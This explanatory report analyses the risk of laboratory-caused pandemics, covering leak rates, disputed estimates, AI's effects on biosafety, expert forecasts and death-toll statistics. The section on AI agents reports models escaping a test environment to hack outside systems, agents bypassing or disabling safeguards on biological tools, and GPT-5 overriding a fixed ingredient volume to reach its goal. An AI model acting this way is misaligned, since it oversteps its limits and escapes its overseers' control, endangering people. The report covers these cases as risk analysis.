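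The past rate of pandemics caused by research depends heavily on whether the 1977 influenza pandemic and Covid-19 began that way. If both did, there have been two in roughly fifty years, or 4% a year, which gives about a 34% chance of at least one per decade. If only one did, the figures are 2% a year and 18% per decade. Someone who excludes 1977 and considers a research origin for Covid-19 as likely as not would count half an event, which gives 1% a year. Starting the count in 1977 because a pandemic began that year also pushes the estimate up.

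If neither began with research, the observed rate over fifty years is zero. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *N* years without an event, rates up to about 3/*N* a year are still compatible with the record, which here means up to about 6% a year. So excluding Covid-19 does not show that the danger is small.

### Accidents in state weapons programmes

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, so its record can test whether accident rates from civilian laboratories hold elsewhere. Shulman (2020), in *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release*, estimates that its staff worked between 200,000 and one million person-years over two decades. A set of US government laboratories had one infection for every 100 person-years. At that rate, the Soviet staff would have had 2,000 to 10,000 infections.

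The accounts are broadly consistent with that. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the programme, described repeated accidents with plague, anthrax and other agents, and thought that dozens of staff had died, perhaps more than 100. Shulman warns that Alibek's reliability is in doubt. An older Western survey found that 4.2% of laboratory infections were fatal. At that rate, 2,000 infections would have caused about 84 deaths.

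Shulman explains that the programme's frequent accidents did not cause a pandemic because almost none of the agents its scientists studied could spread widely from person to person. The main exceptions were influenza and smallpox, and an effective smallpox vaccine existed. In 1971 an open-air test near the Aral Sea infected ten people with smallpox and killed three, all unvaccinated. Officials stopped traffic and vaccinated 50,000 people, and the outbreak ended.

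The past offers limited reassurance, because the Soviet programme tried to develop deadlier pandemic agents and failed because 1980s biotechnology was not good enough. A future programme that succeeded, with the same accident rate, could accidentally cause a pandemic. Shulman thinks accidental release would then be more likely than deliberate use, since a weapon that spreads everywhere would also kill the population of the state that built it. He also notes that no engineered pandemic has been seen, which is some evidence that no state has secretly run such a programme on a large scale in recent decades.

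### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimates concern experiments that make bird flu more transmissible between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported a pause in US funding for this work. They started from four infections in BSL-3 laboratories over fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), a rate of at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. They multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, and got a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such work.

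They acknowledged that the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, because the government did not publish separate figures, so the true rate for BSL-3 must be higher. But they also acknowledged that most of the disputed flu experiments take place in laboratories with precautions beyond ordinary BSL-3. The US infectious disease institute recorded a much higher rate, with three infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. A laboratory with ten such workers would have nearly a 10% chance of an infection each year, about fifty times the select-agent figure. Weissman used this rate to estimate the chance of a leak in Wuhan, so his conclusion about Covid-19 cannot independently support the rate.

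Klotz's estimates vary for much the same reason. In *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, he counted only infections that initially escaped notice. The select-agent reports contained 10 clear cases and four possible ones in 4,067 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.25% to 0.34% per laboratory per year. The NIH reports contained 13 cases, a rate of 1.6% to 2.8%. Klotz got the 1.6% figure by assuming that every laboratory in the NIH reports had operated since 2004 and had no such infections before its first report. He could not explain why the NIH rates were so much higher. Four of the 13 NIH cases were latent tuberculosis infections, which had not made the workers ill, and laboratories with select agents may be more careful because federal investigators enforce the rules.

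In a later step, Klotz mistakenly presents the 5% to 15% from Merler and colleagues as the chance that a release starts a pandemic. It is the chance that nobody detects the escape. Some detected outbreaks would also get out of control, so for a highly transmissible virus this mistake makes his estimate too low.

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, took their worst case from a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. The US Department of Homeland Security first estimated a 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection over the building's 50-year life. After criticism, it lowered the estimate to 0.11%. Converted to yearly probabilities, the two estimates differ about a thousandfold. A committee of the National Research Council rejected the lower estimate because it rested on "overly optimistic and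 unsupported estimates of human error rates". Klotz and Sylvester therefore preferred the higher one, although an estimate for a livestock virus may not apply to human influenza.

Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, faced the same shortage of data in its 2016 risk assessment for the NIH. It borrowed rates of human error from transport, chemical plants and nuclear power, because nobody had completed a comprehensive study of human reliability in biological laboratories. It also judged the evidence too poor to predict how often accidents would cause infections, and mainly compared the risk of one kind of experiment with another. These comparisons can show which experiments need the most care, but not whether the total risk is acceptable. Klotz objects that the incident reports already contain enough data to measure error directly.

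Fouchier, who led some of the bird flu experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, reached a far lower figure. He argued that Lipsitch and Inglesby had applied an average rate to a laboratory that was safer than average. None of the American infections from 2004 to 2010 involved a virus, so he began with a yearly rate below 1 in 70,000 for each person with access, then reduced it for each safeguard. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every step.

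| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Size of the reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 times | No data support the number, and staff may carry material out by mistake |
| Vaccination prevents infection | About 3 times | The original rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Prompt antiviral treatment prevents infection | 5 times | It works only if someone notices the exposure and the drug works on the altered virus |
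| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 times | A reduction of 5 to 8 times is more realistic |
| Quarantine limits contacts | 100 times | No data support the number, and an undetected case would not be in quarantine |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | The experiments were meant to reveal how flu might spread among people |

The first three reductions bring the chance of an infection in Fouchier's ten-person laboratory below one in a million per year. After applying the other three as well, he estimated that an infection would spread to another person less than once in 33 billion years, and he called the probability "negligible".

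Fouchier's strongest point is that the infections Lipsitch, Inglesby and Klotz took from the select-agent reports mostly involved bacteria, and flu may be harder or easier to catch in a laboratory. Klotz replies that people make mistakes at a similar rate whatever they are handling. That may be true, but the chance of falling ill after dropping a tube still depends on what was in it. Even so, the absence of viral infections over 2,044 laboratory-years is weaker evidence than Fouchier implies. It is compatible with any rate up to about 0.15% per laboratory-year, by the usual rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened, and that is not far below the 0.2% he was criticising.

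Fouchier's multiplication is also less reliable than it looks, because treatment and quarantine both depend on noticing the exposure and so can fail together. He multiplied a fivefold reduction in risk by a hundredfold one to get a 500-fold reduction. But if one infection in ten went unnoticed, the two measures together could reduce the risk at most tenfold, however well they worked in the other nine.

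Whether ferret results apply to humans affects the benefits of the experiments as well as the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a hypothetical case in which a quarter of the altered viruses would be dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which they would still consider exceptionally high, and three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false. Fouchier replies that animal research can teach scientists how transmission works even if its results do not apply directly to humans.

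### From one laboratory to many

A small yearly chance at one laboratory becomes larger when many laboratories work for many years. Klotz uses the same formula as for one place over several years, with *n* laboratories and *y* years:

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿʸ

Here *p* is the chance of an escape per laboratory-year. Thirty laboratories operating for ten years make 300 laboratory-years. If *p* is 0.002, the chance of no escapes in that time is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of at least one. If *p* is 0.000001, the chance of at least one is about 0.03%.

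If 10% of escapes become pandemics, multiplying *p* by 10% and then applying the formula gives a 5.8% chance of a pandemic in the decade. Simply multiplying 45% by 10% gives 4.5%, which is too low because it ignores the possibility of several escapes, each with its own chance of spreading. Klotz and Sylvester used this shortcut in their worst case and reported a 27% chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories over ten years, but their inputs imply about 51%.

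| Chance of an escape per laboratory-year | At least one escape in a decade | At least one pandemic in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (Klotz, lower figure from NIH reports) | 99% | 38% |
| 0.2% (Lipsitch and Inglesby) | 45% | 5.8% |
| 0.015% (upper limit from the absence of viral infections, with Fouchier's tenfold gain in safety) | 4.4% | 0.45% |
| 0.0001% (Fouchier) | 0.03% | 0.003% |

The chance of a pandemic is roughly 2,000 times as high at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate as at Fouchier's. Almost all of that gap comes from *p*, which is 0.002 for the first and 0.000001 for the second, because every row uses the same number of laboratories and the same 10%. In reality, the number of laboratories and the 10% would vary too. The 10% would be far too high for a bacterium that rarely passes between people and could be too low for a flu virus as transmissible as the one in 1918. The calculation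 also counts every infection as an escape, although some workers would isolate themselves in time. AI could change both the number of laboratories and the risk at each.

Fouchier claimed his figure only for his own laboratory and said others would need similar precautions, so it should not be applied to all 30 laboratories. If each laboratory had a one-in-a-million chance of an escape per year, 1,000 laboratories would have an escape about once in a thousand years, yet SARS escaped from three laboratories within about a year. The 0.2% rate may well be too high for a carefully run flu laboratory, but one in a million is not credible as a world average.

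The formula also gives every laboratory the same risk, but the risk can be concentrated in a few. One laboratory in Beijing accounted for four of the six SARS escapes. Suppose that 29 laboratories match Fouchier's one in a million and a thirtieth has a 2% chance of an escape each year. The chance of at least one escape in a decade is then about 18%, and the chance of a pandemic is about 2%, nearly all of it from the thirtieth laboratory.

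## How advanced AI could change the chance of an accident

AI could raise or lower the number of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, the rate of escapes from each, and the share of escapes that spread. More research creates more opportunities for error, but replacing laboratory workers with robots exposes fewer people to infection. Nobody appears to have measured AI's net effect on accidents, so the evidence concerns the steps that could lead to an accident.

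GovAI gives three reasons for paying more attention to biosafety. First, laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. Second, AI is increasing both the ability to do advanced biological work and the number of people attempting it, which may raise the total risk. Third, AI may spread the work to "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and newcomers with no capacity for biosafety. These actors have benign or ambiguous intentions but work outside or at the margins of standard safety procedures. Past infections and escapes support the first reason. The other two are partly predictions, and their importance depends on which organisms the additional people handle.

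### More experiments and more laboratories

If AI helps scientists think of more experiments worth doing, laboratories will do more of them. Unless each experiment becomes safer, accidents will increase in proportion to the number of experiments. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, doubling the number of laboratories from 30 to 60 would raise the chance of at least one escape in a decade from 45% to 70%. If one escape in ten starts a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic in the decade would rise from 5.8% to 11.3%.

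The supply of AI tools for biology is growing. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. AI can also increase the number of experiments directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein. According to OpenAI, such laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, and the price of ingredients then becomes the main limit. GPT-5 found mixtures that cut the cost of the protein by 40%, which would let a laboratory run more reactions on the same budget.

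But none of the 36,000 reactions could have started an epidemic. They took place in a liquid extracted from broken-open bacteria, with no pathogen and no living cells, so doing far more of this work would not add to the risk of a pandemic. To show that AI raises that risk by increasing the volume of research, researchers would need to know how much additional work it causes with pathogens that spread between people. No such count seems to exist, and any increase would be hard to attribute to AI. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, found that the number of high-risk laboratories and the frequency of dangerous incidents were already rising.

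### Well-meaning newcomers

Most people who work with dangerous organisms have spent years in laboratories where more experienced colleagues corrected their mistakes. AI could teach a newcomer a procedure without that supervision. A small company might then attempt work it could not have planned before, in a room with poor ventilation and nobody responsible for safety.

Even a few such newcomers could add substantially to the risk of an escape. If thirty established laboratories each have a 0.2% chance of an escape per year, together they have 0.06 expected escapes a year. Three newcomers with a 2% chance each would add another 0.06, doubling the total. The 2% is invented, and the example assumes that the newcomers handle pathogens capable of spreading. Few hobbyists have a reason to handle such pathogens, or a supplier who would sell them the material.

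The best evidence on how AI affects novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless virus.

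Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance, but so few people succeeded that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI did better at growing human cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

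Hong and colleagues recorded which tasks people in the trial completed, but their results do not compare how often the two groups spilled something or skipped a precaution. They also gave everyone biosafety training beforehand, which a hobbyist might never receive. A well-meaning novice who fails to produce a virus may still catch something from the sample he started with, whereas a would-be attacker who fails has no virus to release. If AI helps the novice get further before he fails, he spends more time handling the sample. For accidents, progress through intermediate steps may therefore matter more than the 5.2%. A chatbot could also make a novice safer by telling him to stop or to wear a mask. Researchers could test how AI affects safety by repeating the trial with harmless material and counting mistakes.

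Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. AI already seems to help more with computer-based tasks than with hands-on lab work. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. This gap might cause accidents, because AI could help people plan lab work they lack the manual skill to do safely.

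### Organisms with unpredicted properties

Laboratory staff choose their precautions based on how an organism spreads and what it does to people. They have much less of this information when the organism is new. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes and other structures, could make new organisms more common.

The most advanced example so far involves bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues (*Science*, August 2026), describes using AI to generate complete phage genomes, with a small, well-studied phage as the template. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that 16 of roughly 300 designs produced viable viruses. These grew with differing success in the laboratory, and one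 had a protein from a distantly related phage in its shell. The team had to build and test the phages to learn which designs worked and how well.

The team limited the danger by working with phages, which do not infect people, and by keeping viruses that cause disease out of the models' training data. The second safeguard is weaker because anyone with a copy of a model can train it further. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers partly restored the missing ability in one of the models this way.

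The experiment is weaker evidence about human pathogens than its novelty might suggest. According to a review of an earlier draft on PREreview, a site for public comments on unpublished papers, the team had not compared the models with simpler methods, so nobody could tell how much the AI had contributed. Chan and colleagues cite later work showing that the viable designs stay close to known phages. They also found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and showing that it worked. An organism needs several properties at once to cause an epidemic, including the ability to multiply in people, pass between them and evade their immune systems. Since about 95% of the phage designs failed even with a template to follow, a researcher trying to make something harmless would be very unlikely to get all these properties by chance.

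Surprises are more likely when researchers modify an organism that already lives in people. Suppose a company asks an AI model to redesign a gut bacterium so that it survives longer in the intestine. The same change might help it survive in a drain after a spill, and the company would find out only if it tested for that. CNAS similarly warns that a faulty AI tool could lead researchers towards promising drugs with unexpected side effects. The extreme case would be mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because researchers would have no natural relatives to study to predict how they would behave.

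### Laboratories that run faster than people can check

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. A fault can therefore repeat many times before anyone sees it:

flawed experiments before discovery = experiments per day × share that are flawed × days until someone notices

Suppose a technician does ten experiments a day, 1% of them are flawed, and a supervisor checks the work every five days. The technician would do an average of 0.5 flawed experiments between checks. A robotic system that does 1,000 experiments a day with the same error rate would do 50. Even if the robots made only a tenth as many errors per experiment, they would do five flawed experiments between checks, which is still ten times as many as the technician.

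The GPT-5 run shows which parts of the work an AI system can already do and which parts people still did. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report a six-month effort to make one fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, interpreted the results and designed the next round. A program checked that each design used available ingredients in permitted volumes before the robots ran it. People wrote every protocol that the robots followed, prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, bought the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and improved the bacterial extract and the DNA between rounds.

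These checks worked well but not perfectly. In the six main rounds, the robots ran 480 plates, each with hundreds of tiny wells, and the team later found that two had basic design flaws. For one of them, GPT-5 had written code that converted units wrongly, so the wells contained only two sugars and made no protein. Smith and colleagues reasonably present this rate of 0.4% as a good result. Each error wasted a plate. But the rate can't be applied to work with pathogens, where both the errors and the checks would be different.

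Other systems have gone further in some respects. Chan and colleagues describe a robot that grew living cells about as well as people do, with AI models writing its instructions and watching for procedural errors. In another project, a robot assembled DNA correctly in three experiments using instructions written by an OpenAI model. If developers combine these abilities, the next run may need less human work than the GPT-5 run, for which people wrote the protocols.

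Shared software could also cause accidents at many laboratories at once. The usual formula for combining their risks assumes that accidents are independent, which is roughly true when different people make different mistakes. If 30 laboratories use the same program and an update contains a fault, all 30 may make the same mistake in the same week. The average number of accidents over many years might not change, but the accidents would come in clusters, and health authorities would have to trace several outbreaks at the same time. People can also repeat a mistake for a long time, as the US defence laboratory did when it sent out live anthrax for 12 years, but software could spread a mistake to more places in less time.

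CNAS expects automated laboratories to have the same problems that automation has caused in other complex systems. It also warns that competition between companies and countries could lead them to put speed before safety. However, no pathogen is known to have escaped because of an autonomous laboratory's error, and the GPT-5 run involved nothing infectious. Automation also removes the most common route out of a laboratory, which is a worker who catches a disease and carries it home. But a laboratory staffed by robots would still need air filters, drains and waste treatment, and failures in such systems caused the leaks at Sverdlovsk (a missing filter), Pirbright (a defective pipe) and Lanzhou (expired disinfectant).

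### AI agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no human approval for each step. If an agent connected to laboratory equipment released a pathogen by taking an unauthorised step to finish its task, that would be a biological accident, provided nobody had set it up to do harm. In 2026, AI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into outside computer systems, in what CNAS called the first publicly known incident of its kind.

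No comparable biological case appears to be publicly known. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from an industry body that includes leading AI companies, describes none and treats the danger mainly as a future one. According to the briefing, AI agents may soon coordinate whole biological projects with limited human involvement, which could make harmful activity harder to notice and interrupt. It also cites experiments suggesting that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into individual biological tools. The briefing is mostly about misuse, but a safeguard that an AI agent can switch off would be just as useless against an accident.

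The GPT-5 run contains a small, harmless example of the same pattern. In the other flawed plate, GPT-5 broke a rule while pursuing its assigned goal of a cheaper mixture. It tried to override the fixed volume of a basic ingredient to fit in more of the others. The checking program let the design through, and the robots ran it with more liquid in each well than the team had allowed. Smith and colleagues learned of the gap in the rule only afterwards, and then changed the program to prevent a repeat.

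The step from a computer network to a pathogen is much larger. An AI agent can cause a biological release only if somebody has connected it to machines that hold or can make a dangerous organism, and if its commands can cause the release without further human action. At Ginkgo, people had to load every ingredient. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could remove some of these barriers. CNAS says that most of them screen orders for malicious activity but some do not. Screening for malice might not stop an accident, because the order could come from a legitimate customer's AI agent. This pathway has the weakest biological evidence of the five, but it could become a serious danger without any scientific breakthrough if laboratories connect AI agents to more hazardous equipment.

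### What forecasters expect

Because direct evidence is lacking, researchers have asked experts for their judgement. The most widely cited figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The experts' median estimate for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

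If the risk stayed the same every year, a 0.3% annual chance would give about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years, and a 1.5% annual chance would give about 14%. However, the experts gave a figure only for 2028.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute, working with the testing group SecureBio, found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. This does not necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5% a year. An expert who imagined AI reaching this level in 2030 may have imagined that it would also be capable of much else. After learning that AI got there in 2025, the expert could conclude that the test was easier or less relevant than it had seemed.

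A follow-up survey supports this more cautious reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the Institute asked 77 people to predict the result of Hong's trial and the risk of an outbreak. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They gave their first answers after AI had passed the virology test, yet their median estimate of the outbreak risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys asked different people, and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

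The 77 forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices. Their median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when they were asked to suppose that a later trial had found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

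| Survey and assumption | Chance in one year | Equivalent over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, no added assumption | 0.3% | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 14% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |
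| Parry and colleagues, after the trial result | 0.2% | 2% |
| Parry and colleagues, if AI raised novices' success fivefold | 0.7% | 7% |

None of these figures is for accidents alone, because neither survey separated accidental from deliberate releases. The 2025 summary describes the first study as being about how LLMs might enable the use of bioweapons, but the question was about "human-caused" epidemics, with no indication of whether accidents count. Parry and colleagues state that their question covered both accidental and intentional releases. If accidents made up 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% and AI had no effect on them, deliberate release would account for the whole rise to 1.5%, increasing from 0.2% to 1.4%.

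The experts' estimates of the effect of safeguards suggest that they were thinking mainly of misuse. They thought that two measures would bring the risk back down from 1.25% to 0.4%. One would make AI models harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and the other would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Both could stop an attacker or an untrained hobbyist, but they would do little to prevent mistakes by a qualified scientist who is doing more experiments than before in an approved laboratory. If the experts had expected many accidents of that kind, the safeguards should have reduced their estimates less.

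Forecasters also disagreed very widely, which the medians don't show. In Parry's first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. Someone who excludes the 1977 flu and thinks Covid-19 is as likely as not to have come from research would infer a risk of 1% a year from the last half-century, well above the median forecast of 0.3%. That person should either expect laboratories to have become much safer or consider the forecast too low.

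### The sceptics' case

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that public concern is greater than the evidence supports. They reviewed research on whether AI might increase biological risk by giving people information or by helping them design harmful organisms or substances with specialised tools. They judged the studies to be at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods or in how fully they reported those methods. They concluded that the AI models then available posed no immediate risk.

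The evidence that chatbots help people plan biological attacks looks weaker on inspection. In the classroom exercise that first drew attention to the problem, students used chatbots to plan an attack, but no comparison group tried the task with only the internet. A RAND Corporation study with 45 participants added that comparison, and the plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI found no significant benefit among 100 participants either. All these studies measured plans on paper. Carrying out a plan also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They want researchers to examine every step between an idea and actual harm, rather than test only the biological knowledge of AI models.

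Some of this criticism is out of date, because the studies they reviewed tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old. Hong's trial later met part of their demand by observing people in a real laboratory, and its main result favoured the sceptics. But their argument is about attackers, and it applies to some accidents better than others. It is a strong reason to doubt that AI will make large numbers of hobbyists dangerous, because hobbyists also lack materials, equipment and skill. It is much weaker for an established laboratory, which already has all three. If AI causes such a laboratory to do twice as many hazardous experiments, the risk of an accident can double even if its staff gain no new skills.

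The sceptics' demand for evidence still applies to the claim that AI will increase accidents in established laboratories. Anyone who makes this claim should be able to show that AI is increasing the amount of hazardous work and that the accident rate per experiment is not falling just as fast, but at present nobody can show either.

### How AI could prevent accidents

AI could also reduce the number of accidents, most obviously by taking people out of hazardous work. If robots handled infected samples, fewer workers would risk pricking a finger or breathing in a virus. Klotz attributed 79% of select-agent incidents to human error. If automation removed all of those errors and added none, laboratories could do nearly five times as much work before the number of incidents returned to its old level (1 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 4.8). That is an upper limit, because people would still make mistakes when programming,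 loading, cleaning and repairing the machines.

Software may also detect faults that people miss. Early in the GPT-5 run, the model's notes recorded that identical mixtures were giving very different results, with a typical variation of more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff investigated, found that some liquids were too concentrated or were forming solids, and changed them. The typical variation fell to 17%. The fault was unrelated to biosafety, but a similar system could monitor air pressure, freezer stocks and waste treatment and warn staff of trouble. It could also counter practical drift, because a program would keep checking a gauge after a year of normal readings, although staff might stop checking the program.

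AI may make some experiments unnecessary. If a model can predict that a vaccine candidate will fail, nobody needs to grow the virus to test it. But the time and money saved could go to other experiments with the virus, so the total amount of hazardous work might not fall.

Whether AI makes laboratories safer overall depends on how much it increases the amount of hazardous work and how much it lowers the accident rate per experiment. If the amount of work doubles, the accident rate must halve to keep the number of accidents the same, and if the work triples, the rate must fall by two-thirds.

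The improvements may also miss the laboratories that need them most. Robots and monitoring systems are expensive, so wealthy laboratories with good safety records will probably buy them first, while an AI model that gives advice costs little and can reach anyone. Suppose the 30 established laboratories halve their yearly chance of an escape from 0.2% to 0.1%, which lowers the expected number of escapes from 0.06 to 0.03 a year. If cheap AI advice also brings in the three newcomers, each with a 2% chance, they add 0.06, and the total rises to 0.09, which is 50% higher than before the improvements.

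## How severe an accidental pandemic could be

An escaped pathogen might infect a few people or a large share of humanity. Very few laboratory accidents have led to large outbreaks, so researchers have to rely mostly on natural epidemics to estimate how severe such an outbreak could be. The historical record gives a rough idea of how often an outbreak becomes a disaster, but it is a poor guide to the worst that could happen.

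### Death tolls of past pandemics

The 1918 influenza was the deadliest flu pandemic on record, but estimates of its toll differ more than fivefold. Few countries kept reliable death records then, and doctors had no test for the virus. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, give 17 to 100 million deaths. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, give 20 to 100 million and cite 32 million as an accepted figure. Cirillo and Taleb use the midpoint of their range, 58.5 million, to calculate that a pandemic of the same relative size would kill about 194 million people today.

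The 1977 flu was far milder. It is commonly said to have killed 700,000 people worldwide, but this is a rough estimate, because ordinary seasonal flu also kills several hundred thousand people in a typical year and few people who die of flu have a laboratory test. The pandemic was mild partly because flu usually kills the old, and most people over about 25 had been exposed to a similar strain before. Cirillo and Taleb omit it from their list of 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths.

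Governments reported about seven million Covid-19 deaths to WHO, which considers the true toll much higher. WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) for 2020 and 2021 alone, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Excess deaths include people who died of Covid-19 without being tested and people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. The two-year estimate is about twenty times the commonly quoted toll of the 1977 flu.

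### What limits the number of deaths

The toll of a pandemic is a product of three numbers:

deaths = population × share of people infected × share of the infected who die

If half of the world's 8 billion people caught a virus that killed 0.5% of them, 20 million would die. A virus that spread as widely would have to kill 20% of the people it infected to kill 800 million, a tenth of humanity. That is a far higher share than any known pandemic flu has killed.

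The number of people who catch the disease depends partly on how contagious it is, which is measured by R₀. In the simplest epidemic model, people mix at random and never change their habits. New infections start to fall once 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, which is half at an R₀ of 2 and two-thirds at an R₀ of 3. People still catch the disease during the decline, so the total infected by the end reaches about 80% of the population at an R₀ of 2 and 94% at an R₀ of 3. Raising R₀ from 2 to 3 therefore adds less than a fifth to the number of deaths, whereas tripling the lethality triples the number of deaths. A higher R₀ still matters a great deal at the start because it makes the outbreak harder to contain.

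Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, explain that deadlier pathogens often spread less well, so evolution may work against the most lethal strains. They know of no existing disease that is extremely contagious, extremely lethal, resistant to treatment and able to reach the whole world. Each of these properties exists in some disease, however. For example, untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and the 1918 flu reached almost every human community. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that biotechnology could combine properties that evolution tends to keep apart.

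A pandemic can be far more severe when people have no immunity. When European diseases reached Native American peoples with no immunity to them, the Massachusett lost 86% of their population and the Western Abenaki 98%, although several diseases often arrived together. A repeat is less likely now. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued that mass death in a connected world would require a pathogen new to everybody, because existing ones have few unexposed populations left to reach. A laboratory could be a source of such a pathogen, or of an old one to which immunity has faded.

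People also change their behaviour when others around them are dying. Marani and colleagues cite modelling work in which Covid-19 would have caused up to eight times as many deaths in some countries if nobody had tried to slow it. A deadlier disease would presumably frighten people into staying at home sooner, but staying at home helps less if people can pass the disease on before they feel ill.

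Medicine is the remaining limit on severity, and it may work better against an accidental outbreak than a natural one. The laboratory would already know the pathogen's genome and might have a vaccine candidate, which could save weeks if staff reported the escape at once. Research that had made the pathogen resistant to existing drugs or vaccines would remove much of that advantage.

### Estimating the tail from past epidemics

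Because the factors multiply, a pandemic in which several of them are bad at once can be thousands of times worse than a typical one. In Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics, which runs from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19, the median toll is 76,000 deaths, but a few enormous epidemics raise the average to 4.9 million.

Statisticians often describe such data with a power law:

chance that an outbreak kills more than *x* people = (*x*₀ / *x*)^α

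Here *x*₀ is the death toll of the smallest outbreak in the data and α is the exponent. Every tenfold increase in deaths makes an outbreak about three times less likely if the exponent is 0.5 and ten times less likely if it is 1, so a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. If the exponent is 1 or less and nothing limits the size of an outbreak, the average death toll is infinite.

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve of this kind to the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, roughly a third of their list, and got an exponent of about 0.62. Since no disease can kill more people than are alive, they set an upper limit of 7.7 billion deaths. The average toll then came to 7 million per epidemic instead of 4.9 million. They conclude that planners should not rely on the average of past death tolls, because it leaves out rare disasters that have not happened yet.

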